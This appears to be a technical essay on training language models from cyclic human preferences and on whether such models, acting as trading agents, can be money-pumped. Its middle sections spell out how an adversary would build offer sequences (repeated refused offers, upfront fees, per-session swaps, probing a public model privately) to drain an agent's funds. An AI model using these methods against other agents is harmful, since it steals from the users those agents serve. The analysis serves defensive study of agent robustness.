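Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks. When they combined several subpopulations to create cyclic preferences, self-play consistently found a minimax policy, while training on a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. There is less evidence from language models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) examines a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, and notes that the published results for its main version came from one base model and a proprietary annotator. It was therefore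 unclear whether the gains would carry over to other models.

### One policy answers and another improves

Pásztor and colleagues let the two players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. Economists call this kind of game a Stackelberg game. The objective is

max over Leaders of min over Followers of P(the Leader's answer beats the Follower's)

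The Follower's best reply to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A. The Leader therefore does best with the answer that wins most often against its best reply. A wins 40% of the time against C, C wins 35% against B, and B wins 25% against A. So the Leader always gives A, if training doesn't also keep it close to a reference policy.

Repeating the improvement step three times takes the agent from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, even though a majority approves of each step (60%, then 65%, then 75%). The majority-following agent was money-pumped through the same swaps in the same order, but here nobody charges a fee. When offered only two options, the Follower always picks the one the majority prefers, so its choices form a cycle.

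Pásztor and colleagues consider this walk an advantage, and for a user looking for a good answer it is. In the running example, a user who keeps asking until their top-ranked answer appears needs 1.85 answers on average with the Leader and Follower, compared with about 3.3 with independent draws from the minimax policy. That user stops when satisfied, but an agent that applies the Follower to its own purchases has no such stopping point, because whatever it holds, a majority prefers something else.

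Koriyama and Liang study a gentler version in which each step favours better answers but is also pulled towards the reference policy. They prove that repeating this step makes the probabilities of the answers settle to fixed values, but the agent can keep switching between answers. In the running example, if each step weights an answer by e raised to ten times its lead over 50% (so e^1 for C when the agent has A), the long-run shares are about 38% A, 29% B and 33% C. The agent still moves from A to C 72% of the time, from C to B 77% of the time and from B to A 91% of the time.

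The experiments do not show whether a trained language model goes round a cycle. Pásztor and colleagues built a preference model from ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, treating each attribute as one annotator. For 57% of prompts, the preferences among 20 answers contained at least one cycle. The trained Follower's answers beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time, and the Leader tied with a model trained by Nash learning. In tests with up to five answers per prompt, the researchers scored the best answer so far on each attribute. That measure can show that an early answer was good, but not whether the model later returned to it.

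### Keeping the ranking and the cycle apart

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (Huang et al., ICML 2026) keeps both parts of the preferences by adding a scalar reward to the General Preference Model. The reward is useful when one answer beats everything in a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that the General Preference Model alone cannot represent such an answer for every possible cycle. The hybrid model always can, by giving that answer a large enough reward.

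Suppose annotators overwhelmingly prefer a fourth answer, D, to A, B and C. The minimax policy then always gives D, so the cycle among A, B and C doesn't affect the agent's answers. But the cycle remains in the preference model and would matter again if D became unavailable.

Huang and colleagues use dynamic self-play to train a policy from the hybrid model. In each round, the policy becomes more likely to give answers that do well against its current answers. In round t, the ranking part of the preference score has weight 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, the value in the main experiments, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round. Both weights approach 1 over time, and the average policy approaches the minimax policy of the full preferences. In the long run, the method therefore gives the same 30%, 20% and 50% as Nash learning without a pull, and the same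 circle when the agent solves the objective again for each pair.

The published runs were much shorter than that. In the running example, the cyclic part adds 0.71 to the log odds of each step of the cycle, and the ranking part takes 0.30 away from C over A. With the scheduled weights, the score favours A over C until round 7, so A beats both other answers in every round before that. The main comparison stopped after three rounds. If the hybrid model had split the running example's votes in this way, the policy would never have trained on a cycle. (A learned split may be different. Huang and colleagues found that the cyclic part of one of their models probably also captured some of the ranking.)

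The final models did well on benchmarks where GPT models judge the answers. With preference models built on the small Gemma-2B, the hybrid model and dynamic self-play won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Ordinary self-play won 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry model and 42.1% with the General Preference Model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length, the full method reached 44.75%, of which the changing schedule contributed 1.75 points. But with a preference model based on Llama 3.1, keeping the preferences fixed gave a slightly better score in the second round on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations.

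Benchmark scores are weak evidence about cycles, and the clearest evidence comes from the synthetic data, in which one answer beat three others that formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognize the best answer, then to 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy, so it can evidently represent a cycle when the data contain a strong one.

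### From ranking answers to trading goods

So far, A, B and C have been answers to one prompt. In a market, the agent's prompt is instead an offer to trade, such as C for the A it holds, which it can accept or refuse. This weakens the protection a scalar reward seems to provide, because a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. Accepting C for A and accepting B for C are answers to different prompts, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not require their scores to be consistent.

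Suppose annotators judge each swap by the same preferences as before. Then 60% would trade A for C, 65% would trade C for B, and 75% would trade B for A. A scalar reward can fit all three shares exactly by scoring acceptance above refusal by 0.41, 0.62 and 1.10 respectively. The agent then accepts all three swaps. A scalar reward rules out the cycle only if it gives each good a fixed score, regardless of what the agent holds or what the seller offers.

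Real reward models fall between these cases. The same network scores every prompt, so what it learns about ranking answers will influence how it scores swaps, but the theory doesn't determine how much. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other, if it must score all answers with one shared set of weights on fixed features. If even unanimous preferences can be lost this way, a developer can't count on a consistent ranking of answers carrying over to trades, and an adversary can't count on a cycle carrying over either.

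Revealed-preference tests could show how much carries over, because they check whether an agent's choices could all have come from one utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) reviews several tests of language models. In one, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and was almost perfectly consistent, with an average score above 0.997 out of 1 in each of the four areas tested. In another, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. None of the reviewed tests compares training methods, and no study that does so appears to have come out by early December 2026. It is therefore unknown whether a model trained on cyclic votes with a minimax objective trades in circles more often than one trained on the same votes with a scalar reward.

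## How an adversary would build the sequence of offers

Suppose an agent follows the cyclic majority in the running example (A over B, B over C, C over A) and already holds A. An adversary wants to leave it with A−, which is A minus a fee. The offers that will achieve this depend mostly on how far ahead the agent looks.

### Agents that treat each offer as the last

In the standard pump, the adversary offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. If the agent refuses an offer, the offers end and it keeps what it holds. A myopic agent, which judges each offer as if it were the last, accepts all three and ends up with A−.

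Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) remark in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that one fee is enough to prove the point. A real adversary would charge for every swap, as in the version Rabinowicz describes in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent's preferences must then hold as the fees add up. It must prefer C minus one fee to A, B minus two fees to C minus one fee, and A minus three fees to B minus two fees.

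An agent that plans ahead can still be money-pumped. Gustafsson describes a naive chooser, which compares all the outcomes it could reach, picks an acceptable one and sets out for it without considering whether it will stick to the plan. Choosing among A, A−, B and C, this agent might reject only A−, because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats. It may then set out to get B by accepting the first two swaps. Once it holds B, it can no longer have A for free, so it no longer has that reason to reject A−, and it pays. The loss is not certain, because the agent could have planned to keep A.

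### How looking ahead stops the standard pump

The standard pump fails against an agent that knows the whole sequence and uses backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and basing its earlier ones on them. The agent starts with the last decision, where it would trade B for A−. At the second decision, accepting B therefore means ending up with A−, while refusing means keeping C. The agent prefers C to A, and so presumably to A−, so it would refuse. At the first decision, accepting means ending up with C and refusing means keeping A. The agent prefers C, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second.

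The adversary has made only one ordinary sale, perhaps with a fee that the agent was glad to pay. Rabinowicz gives a general reason why this kind of pump must fail, however many options and rounds it has. The agent correctly predicts where it will end up if it accepts the first offer, so it accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it holds now. Otherwise it refuses, and the offers end.

That last step is the weak point. The defence works only because a refusal makes the adversary go away.

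### Repeating the offers that the agent refuses

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works against agents that use backward induction. The adversary announces that it will make exactly three offers, each depending on what the agent holds at the time: C if it holds A, B if it holds C, and A− if it holds B. If the agent refuses an offer, the adversary makes the same one again. The agent's final holding then depends only on how many offers it accepts.

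| Offers accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

Whatever the agent holds at the third offer, it will accept, because it prefers what it would get and no more offers will follow. At the second offer, it therefore knows that it will accept the next one. If it holds C, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, and it prefers A−, so it accepts. If it still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, and it prefers B, so it also accepts. At the first offer, it knows that it will accept the next two. Accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so it accepts. It therefore accepts all three offers and pays for something it could have kept by refusing them all.

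An agent that refuses an offer now ends up one step further back on the circle than if it had accepted, instead of keeping what it has, and an agent with these preferences always prefers to be one step further on. Rabinowicz uses this to prove that the agent accepts every offer, for any number of options and rounds, as long as the fees never reverse a preference, no matter how many the agent has already paid. An adversary that announces 300 offers and charges for each swap therefore collects 300 fees.

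The seller does not need to intend a money pump. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty uses the example of an ice-cream seller who might be a kindly old man trying to get each customer the flavour they prefer. A recommendation system that always suggests the swap a customer is most likely to accept could produce the same sequence of offers without anyone planning it.

Philosophers object that the agent can reach the second offer still holding A only by refusing the first, which is a mistake according to backward induction. An agent that has just made one mistake may have little reason to trust itself not to make another. Gustafsson shows that such doubt can stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepts the first offer, it will foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C. If it refuses the first offer, it expects to accept the next two and get B. Since it prefers B to C, it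 refuses. Given these expectations, accepting the first offer is irrational, so the foolish refusals would happen only after an irrational move, and it is hard to insist that a rational agent must rule them out.

### Charging the fee before any trade

The Upfront Money Pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoids this difficulty. It puts the offers in the opposite order, and they end when the agent accepts one, not when it refuses. The agent holds A and knows that the adversary will make up to three offers:

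1. The agent can pay the fee and keep A, which gives it A−.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

The agent could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But if it still held A at the third offer, it would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. At the first, it is choosing between A− (A minus the fee) and B, and it prefers A−. So it pays the fee at once to keep itself from taking B at the next offer. A hotel site could do something similar by charging a guest a dollar to lock in their present room before showing two alternatives.

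This pump needs a weaker assumption about the agent's future rationality because, at each offer, the move that backward induction selects ends the sequence. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The agent then reaches the second offer having made no mistakes, so it still trusts itself to choose well. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. The agent then reaches the third offer, still trusting itself, and takes C. But it could foresee this at the second offer, and it prefers B to C, so refusing B was not rational and it must take B. It could foresee that at the first offer, and it prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer was not rational either.

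The proof assumes only that an agent that has made no mistakes so far will keep choosing rationally and expects to do so. The same proof does not work when the adversary repeats refused offers. To show that refusing the first of those offers is a mistake, one would have to show that accepting it leads to A−. That depends on the agent staying rational after it accepts, but the assumption guarantees this only if accepting was rational, which has not yet been shown.

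The Upfront Money Pump also works for longer cycles. The adversary first asks for a fee to keep the first option, then offers the second, the third and so on to the last. It can also be made ruinous. Suppose that for each step of the cycle, the agent still takes the option it prefers if that option costs one cent more than the other, however much both cost. The adversary then writes a long list of offers:

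- keep A for $1,000,000.02
- swap A for B and pay $1,000,000.01
- swap A for C and pay $1,000,000.00
- keep A for $999,999.99
- and so on, down to swapping A for C and paying one cent

The agent prefers each offer to the next one on the list, so by backward induction it accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for what it already had. The list contains about 100 million offers, but the adversary only has to make the first. It is hard to imagine a real agent reasoning like this, but a shorter list would work the same way. If the agent had a spending limit of $100, the adversary would start at $99.99.

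A more sophisticated pump is not always better for the adversary. A myopic agent escapes the Upfront Money Pump because it sees no reason to pay for A when it already has A, so it refuses the fee, refuses B and then takes C.

| | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A− | A− | C |
| Backward induction | C | A− | A− |

An adversary who doesn't know how the agent reasons should repeat refused offers. The philosophical objection to this method is about what rationality requires, which doesn't matter to an adversary who only cares whether the agent accepts.

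Dougherty designed another pump that doesn't require the agent to predict anything. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The adversary offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A, for a fee. Because the agent already has a unit of each good, it can accept any of the offers whether or not it accepts the others. It prefers to accept each one whatever it does about the other two, and if it accepts all three, it ends up with the goods it started with and has paid the fee.

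This method would suit an agent that buys supplies in bulk. It requires the agent's preferences between single units to stay the same however many units it holds, and Dougherty admits that some cyclic preferences change with the number held. Accepting one offer must also not affect how the agent responds to the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is safe to assume of a person, but it is easier to arrange for a software agent if it handles each offer in a fresh session.

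### Ahmed's defence of cyclic agents

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, describes self-regulation, a way for such agents to resist money pumps. Where it can, a self-regulating agent avoids any choice that could lead, through rational later choices, to an outcome it would not pick from all the outcomes at once. It would never pick A− when A is available, so it refuses to pay the fee in the Upfront Money Pump.

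Gustafsson objects that the proof above still shows the refusal to be irrational. Ahmed replies in part that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because the argument is about whether cyclic preferences are rational. But avoiding exploitation matters a great deal to someone whose agent carries a payment card.

A second objection by Gustafsson does describe a way for the agent to lose money. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C, each with a chance of one third. The adversary offers to leave it alone for one fee. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place, and the adversary then offers to swap the good it drew for the next one on the circle, for two fees: C if it drew A, B if it drew C, and A if it drew B. The agent will accept if it still prefers the new good after paying two fees. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves it with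 the same chances of A, B and C as before but costs it two fees, while paying at the start costs only one.

The agent would have chosen neither of these outcomes if it could have kept the original ticket for free. But given its later choices, they are the only two it can reach, so self-regulation cannot rule out either, and the agent pays the single fee. The scheme works against agents that use self-regulation as well as those that rely on backward induction alone, though it requires a random draw and preferences strong enough to hold despite the larger fee.

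To be sure of a profit, an adversary must bring the agent back to where it started. John Cantwell proposed a pump that doesn't guarantee this. The agent first picks one of three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. It then pays for the item it prefers in that pair, though it could have had that item for free from another pair. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, citing Ahmed, reject this as a way to exploit an agent. An agent that started with A may end up with C−, which it prefers to A, and the adversary has had to give up C.

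### What the adversary needs

Each of these pumps works only if the fee is small enough that the agent still prefers to swap. Suppose the agent would pay up to 5 cents to have C instead of A, 8 cents to have B instead of C, and 20 cents to have A instead of B. A flat fee on every swap must stay below 5 cents, so it earns less than 15 cents per cycle. Charging a different fee for each swap could earn almost 33 cents. An adversary who doesn't know these limits can let the agent name any fee above zero, as Dougherty's ice-cream seller does with the customer. The fee doesn't have to be money. In Gustafsson's definition, A− only has to be certainly worse than A in some respect the agent cares about and the same in all others, so slower delivery or a weaker refund policy would do.

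The essay *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* argues that there may be no fee small enough for the agent to accept, because it might prefer A to B by so little that even the smallest coin would change its mind. The usual reply is to charge the fee by lottery, so that the agent has only a tiny probability of paying. Gustafsson notes that the adversary then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing. The essay answers that probabilities can't shrink forever either, because there has to be a physical way to produce them. It concedes that such an agent would be almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the three options. A reply in the discussion below the essay points out that the agent would still trade around the cycle for free any number of times. For software, even free trades use computing time and incur transaction charges.

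The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout. *a confusion about preference orderings* lists among the argument's assumptions that earlier trades don't affect whether the agent wants the next one. Gustafsson replies that an agent which has to change its preferences to escape concedes that something was wrong with them. That settles the philosophical argument, but such an agent still keeps its money. A language model often sees its earlier trades in the same conversation, so it may refuse a third swap it would have accepted if offered alone. A developer can also use this kind of memory as a defence.

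The adversary also needs to know about the cycle, but it can learn this by trial and error. If there are three goods and the agent follows the majority, the agent will accept exactly one of the two goods it doesn't hold. The adversary can therefore learn the cycle's direction with at most two offers, and it loses nothing if the agent refuses one. With 40 products there are 780 pairs, so the search takes longer. But if the agent runs on a publicly available model, the adversary can run the same model privately and look for cycles before making any offers.

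Finally, the adversary needs an agent that either doesn't know what offers are coming or looks ahead in a way the adversary can predict. If each offer arrives without warning and seems to be the final one, the standard pump works even on an agent capable of backward induction. If the agent does look ahead, the adversary has to convince it that the later offers are real, because an agent that doubts anyone will offer it B has no reason to pay a fee to keep A. In both cases the adversary has to spread the swaps over time. If it bundled all three, the agent would see that the package amounts to A minus the fee, and refuse.

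### Losses without a cycle

The same offers can take money from a pair of agents even if neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz gives the example of a married couple who share their assets but make decisions separately. The same could happen to two shopping agents that share one wallet. If the first ranks the options C, A, B and the second prefers B to C, an adversary can charge the first a fee to swap A for C, the second a fee to swap C for B, and the first another fee to swap B for A. The pair then has A again and has paid three fees, although each agent's preferences are consistent.

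Random choice has a similar effect and is much more common, since language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the adversary always offers the next good on the circle, the agent decides each time independently, and the fee is too small to affect its choices. An agent that follows the majority accepts every offer and pays the fee each time.

If an agent accepts each swap as often as annotators voted for it, it accepts C for A 60% of the time, so moving it from A to C takes an average of 1 / 0.60 = 1.67 offers. Moving it from C to B takes 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 offers, and moving it from B back to A takes 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. The adversary therefore collects three fees per full lap of 4.54 offers on average, or about 0.66 fees per offer.

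An agent that samples from the fitted Bradley–Terry model has a consistent ranking (A, then C, then B) but follows it only loosely. It accepts the three swaps 43%, 48% and 58% of the time, so it takes 6.09 offers on average to go round the circle once, and it pays about 0.49 per offer. After 100 offers it has gone round about 16 times, which is easy to mistake for a money pump. If it always chose the option with the higher reward, it would pay at most once, to swap B for A. Starting with C, it would pay nothing, because it ranks C above B.

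The adversary's income therefore depends on both the cycle and the randomness. Offering the goods in the opposite order (B for A, C for B and A for C) helps separate the two effects.

| Agent | Fees per offer | Same, in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 1.00 | 0 |
| Accepts in proportion to the votes | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Samples from the Bradley–Terry model | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
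| Always takes the higher reward | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts every offer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These long-run averages ignore the one or two fees that some agents pay before they stop. The last row matters for language models because they may be inclined to agree. An agent that accepts every offer loses as much as one that follows a cyclic majority, even though it has shown no preferences. An adversary can tell the two apart only by making the offers in the opposite order.

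In the long run, a Bradley–Terry agent pays at most half a fee per offer, whatever its rewards. If the offered good's reward exceeds the held good's by d, the agent accepts after 1 + e^(−d) offers on average. Around a full cycle of three goods, the reward differences add up to zero, so the three terms e^(−d) multiply to 1. Three positive numbers whose product is 1 have an average of at least 1, so each swap takes at least two offers on average. If an agent keeps paying more than half a fee per offer, something besides Bradley–Terry choice must explain it, such as cyclic preferences or a tendency to accept offers.

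But a rate below 0.50 does not rule out a cycle, because the right comparison depends on how random the agent's choices are. If both sampling agents become more decisive, so that the log odds of each choice are ten times as large, the agent that followed the vote shares pays 0.99 per offer, while the Bradley–Terry agent pays only 0.15. A loss of 0.40 per offer would be suspicious for an agent that decisive, but unremarkable for one that chooses almost at random. An agent's losses are evidence of a cycle only to the extent that they exceed a noise baseline, which is the amount that an agent with transitive preferences and equally random choices would lose on the same offers.

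## Whether a minimax objective stops the pump

No other policy beats a minimax policy in more than half of comparisons, even when preferences are cyclic. This protects an agent from the money pump if the agent applies the minimax objective once, to the final outcomes of a whole sequence of trades, because it then never ends up with A−. If it instead applies the objective afresh to each offer, it accepts every swap in the circle.

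### What the guarantee covers

In the running example, the minimax policy gives A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. Counting ties as half a win, it wins exactly half of its comparisons against a rival that always gives the same answer, and therefore against any mixture of the three answers. Swamy and colleagues state a general guarantee that people prefer an answer sampled from the minimax policy to one sampled from any other distribution at least half the time.

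The rival may know the policy's probabilities, but it must choose without seeing which answer the policy has drawn. A rival that saw the draw would respond to A with C, to C with B and to B with A, and would win 65.5% of comparisons. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains the guarantee using an adversary that only picks a distribution over the options.

A trader sees what the agent holds, decides what to offer next, and can return after the agent has accepted. Winning votes earns the trader nothing unless the agent pays a fee. The minimax objective counts only votes, so a policy can meet the minimax guarantee at every step and still lose money.

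The guarantee also depends on what the annotators compared. In Swamy and colleagues' set-up, annotators compare trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent encountered and did in one episode. If an episode is a whole trading session, the guarantee applies to the session. If a language model receives each offer as a separate prompt, the guarantee applies to each answer but not to their combined result.

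### With two options, the majority always wins

Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for C. If it keeps A with probability p, its expected margin against a rival that always takes C is −0.20 × p. The guarantee requires a nonnegative margin, so p must be zero and the agent always swaps. The same reasoning applies to every pair.

An agent that solves the objective again at each offer therefore swaps A for C, C for B and B for A if the fees are too small to change the majorities. It pays one fee per offer, as does an agent that follows the majority.

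This collapse follows from a condition that many people would want a voting rule to meet. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) studies ways to combine individual preferences over lotteries into a collective preference. It keeps two conditions from Arrow's impossibility theorem: the collective preference must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options must not depend on people's preferences about other options. It drops Arrow's requirement that the collective preference be transitive. Exactly one method that treats everyone equally then meets the conditions, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the minimax policies.

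Under that method, the choice between A and C depends only on how many people prefer each to the other. A developer who requires that B not affect this choice therefore also gets the cycle. To escape it, the agent must consider something besides the two options offered, such as what it has already given up or paid.

The collapse can also happen without any training on trades. Hosseini and colleagues propose Best-of-Nash, which leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several answers to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and draws its reply from the minimax policy over that sample. With 64 different essays, that policy may well be a mixture, but when the only possible answers are "accept" and "refuse", Best-of-Nash gives whichever the preference model favours.

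### Why A− gets no weight among the final outcomes

Now suppose the agent applies the objective once to all four final outcomes: A, B, C and A−. Assume that A− does no better than A against B or against C, and that a majority prefers A to A−. Every minimax policy then gives A− zero weight. This is a derivation from the definition of a minimax policy, not a published theorem, but it takes only a few lines:

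1. No option can have a positive expected margin against a minimax policy, because a rival that always chose that option would win. The policy's margin against itself is zero, so every option it uses has an expected margin of exactly zero.
2. Suppose the policy gives A− some probability w above zero, and gives A probability a. The expected margin of A− against the policy is then zero.
3. Let m be A's margin over A−. A does at least as well as A− against B and C. It beats A− by m, while A− only ties with itself, and it ties with itself, while A− loses to it by m. A's expected margin therefore exceeds that of A− by at least m × (w + a).
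4. A's expected margin is then positive, which contradicts the first step. So w must be zero.

The proof works for any number of other options. It also rules out any other outcome with an avoidable fee, as long as the same outcome without the fee is in the set. In the running example, adding A− leaves the weights at 30%, 20% and 50%. If everyone prefers A to A−, A− wins only 35% of comparisons against this policy.

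But most annotators still prefer A− to B. When those are the only two options, as in the last swap of the standard pump, the same objective always selects A−. Removing A and C from the set therefore raises the probability of A− from zero to one.

Laslier and Laslier (2013) prove a related result in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* for tournaments, in which one option in each pair always wins. A tournament has a unique best lottery, and an option gets zero weight in it exactly when the option loses to that lottery. They also study a simple learner that draws options from an urn and adds a ball for each winner. If it compares two options at a time, the shares of A, B and C can keep circling, but if it compares three at a time, they converge to the best lottery. In both cases, the share of any option with zero weight in the best lottery goes to zero.

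If each majority in the running example were unanimous, A− would beat B but lose to A and C, and its weight would be zero. A learner could therefore learn to avoid A− without settling on a mixture of the other three. But A would have to be in the urn, and it no longer is when an agent holds B and can only swap it for A−.

### A best lottery, until the draw

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives two replies to the money pump. The first is that the pump adds strategy and deception to what should be a simple question of choice, and that a sensible person who understood the game would not play. The second, based on a result Germain Kreweras published in 1961, is that an agent with cyclic preferences can still have a best option if it is allowed to choose a lottery.

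Fishburn represents preferences with a function φ that takes two lotteries instead of one. The agent prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive, and φ(q, p) is always −φ(p, q). The value of φ(p, q) is the average of φ over all the pairs of outcomes the two lotteries could produce. Such preferences can cycle among A, B and C, yet some mixture of the three is at least as good as every other mixture. If φ is the annotators' margin, that mixture is the minimax policy of 30% A, 20% B and 50% C. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces such mixtures, called maximal lotteries, to Kreweras and Fishburn and presents them as a remedy for the lack of a best option in Condorcet's paradox.

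Brandl and Brandt use this to answer the money-pump argument. They argue that the trader succeeds only by splitting up the options so that the agent never chooses from all the mixtures at once. An agent that could do so would pick its best mixture and would not want to exchange it later. They also quote Fishburn's remark in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) that the pump "applies transitive thinking" about money to an intransitive world. That is a fair point about rationality, but it does little to reassure a user, whose preference for more money over less is transitive.

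Before the draw, no option is strictly preferred to the best lottery. Once the draw gives the agent a particular good, however, a majority prefers another, so a trader who waits until then can always find a swap with majority support. The lottery protects the agent only if the agent sticks with the result, and the reason for doing so has to come from outside the minimax objective.

An agent holding the lottery can also be pumped before the draw if it accepts swaps between things it considers equally good. Fishburn points out that when three options form a cycle, the best lottery ties with every mixture of them, which makes it a worst lottery as well. The agent would pay nothing to leave the lottery, but has no reason to keep it either. A trader can give the agent A for the lottery at no charge, sell it C and then B for a fee each time, and swap the lottery back for B, again at no charge.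 Keeping the current holding in case of a tie would prevent this.

A trader gains nothing by selling fresh draws, though, and has to offer particular goods instead. If the agent drew C and could pay to draw again, it would refuse, because the lottery only ties with C and the fee would make it worse.

When a good can be divided, a random draw may be unnecessary. Brandl and Brandt give the example of 100 delegates who must split a national budget among education, transportation, health and the military. There are four proposals, and majority preferences among the first three (A, B and C) form a cycle. The best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, which allocates 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transportation, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. The delegates can adopt this mixture permanently, and no majority prefers any single proposal or other mixture to it.

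An agent managing a portfolio could do the same, so the reply would be much stronger for investments than for hotel rooms. The calculation assumes that the value of a mixture comes from comparing its parts pair by pair. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this leaves out diminishing returns and goods that are worth more together, both of which matter in real budgets.

### When the menu changes

Brandl and Brandt prove that the choice of best mixtures is consistent across menus. If the agent picks a mixture from a large set, it still picks it from a smaller set that contains it. In the budget example, withdrawing the fourth proposal changes nothing. But this consistency does not guarantee protection from a trader who keeps changing the offer, because it does not restrict the choice between A and C when the mixture of A, B and C is unavailable.

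A seller can exploit this by withdrawing one good at a time. With all three goods available, the agent in the running example picks C half the time. If the seller withdraws A, the agent picks B, because a majority prefers B to C. If the seller then restocks A and withdraws C, the agent picks A. If the seller next restocks C and withdraws B, the agent picks C. If the agent pays to exchange goods each time its choice changes, the seller has a money pump.

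Adding near-copies of a product is a less effective way to steer the agent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists clone consistency among the properties of maximal lotteries. This means that duplicates of an option do not affect the chances of the others. Three versions of C would share its 50%, while A and B would keep their 30% and 20%. With a scalar reward, those copies moved B to the top of the ranking. A minimax policy over the full menu therefore stops a seller from steering the agent by listing the same product several times, but not by hiding a product.

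### How training weakens the guarantee

In practice, training only approximates a minimax policy, and the error can be small when measured in votes but large when measured in money. Hosseini and colleagues measure the approximation error by the duality gap, which is the best rival's win rate against a policy minus that policy's own worst win rate. The gap is zero for an exact minimax policy.

A policy that gives A− 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50% always pays the fee where it should have given A for free. If every annotator notices the fee, a rival that always gives A wins 65% of comparisons and the gap is 30 percentage points. If the fee is in the small print and only 52% of annotators prefer A to A−, the rival wins 50.6% and the gap is only 1.2 points. The policy is then nearly perfect by the usual measure, even though it pays an avoidable fee 30% of the time.

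If annotators notice a fee, one cent counts as much as $1,000, since either makes the preference for A unanimous. Training on comparisons therefore works best against avoidable fees when annotators see the price clearly and the options are otherwise identical.

Errors in the preference model can make the minimax policy choose A− and never A. Suppose the model again gives A only 52% against A−, and also gives A− 43% against C instead of the correct 40%. The exact minimax policy for this matrix chooses A− 32% of the time, B 15%, C 53% and A 0%. The zero-weight proof doesn't apply, because in this matrix A− does better than A against C.

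Hosseini and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most three times the preference model's typical error multiplied by a measure of coverage. The coverage measure is 4 when the original model gives four answers equally often. In that case, the typical error must be at most 0.1 of a percentage point to guarantee a gap of at most 1.2 points. Estimating a nearly even vote to that precision takes about 250,000 votes per pair. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, but in practice the bound doesn't rule out a pump that charges small fees.

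Most training methods include a pull toward a reference policy, which has mixed effects. Ma and colleagues show that a suitable penalty of this general kind makes the equilibrium more stable. When the preference matrix changes, the policy changes at most in proportion, and it changes less if the penalty is stronger. But the equilibrium condition that Horwitz and colleagues give multiplies each option's reference probability by a positive number, so A− can no longer have exactly zero weight. If the reference policy gives all four outcomes equal probability and the strength of the pull, τ, is 0.1, the policy chooses A− about 4% of the time when everyone notices the fee, and about 24% of the time when only 52% of annotators prefer A to A−.

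The guarantee also becomes narrower. The objective ensures that the policy wins at least half of comparisons against rivals no further from the reference policy than it is, but rivals further away can win more than half. For example, with τ at 0.1 and only A, B and C available, a rival that always gives A wins 51.8% of comparisons against the policy.

When the agent faces one offer at a time, the pull toward the reference policy makes its choice random again. With two options, the condition simplifies so that the agent's odds of accepting equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^((s − 0.5)/τ), where s is the share of annotators who favour the swap. The table shows the agent's resulting chance of accepting each swap, and what it pays in the long run if fees are too small to affect the votes.

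| Reference policy and pull | C for A | B for C | A for B | Fees per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Accepts half of offers, τ = 0.1 | 73% | 82% | 92% | 0.82 |
| Accepts half of offers, τ = 1 | 52% | 54% | 56% | 0.54 |
| Accepts 1% of offers, τ = 0.1 | 3% | 4% | 11% | 0.04 |

A stronger pull toward an even-handed reference policy never brings the loss below half a fee per offer, which is what a coin-flipping agent would lose. A reference policy that refuses nearly everything does protect the agent, but it does so by making the agent reluctant to trade. About 64% of the time, the agent in the last row would also refuse a swap that 90% of annotators favour.

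Horwitz and colleagues warn that existing Nash-learning methods maximize the expected share of comparisons won, so a policy can do well on average while failing systematically on particular prompts. If one training prompt in 10,000 involves a trade, a policy could fail on every such prompt and hardly lower its win rate. They propose replacing the expected share with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. That could help if the training data included money pumps and annotators recognized the losses, but they tested it on safety and preference win rates for answers, not on trading.

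### Making the trader part of the game

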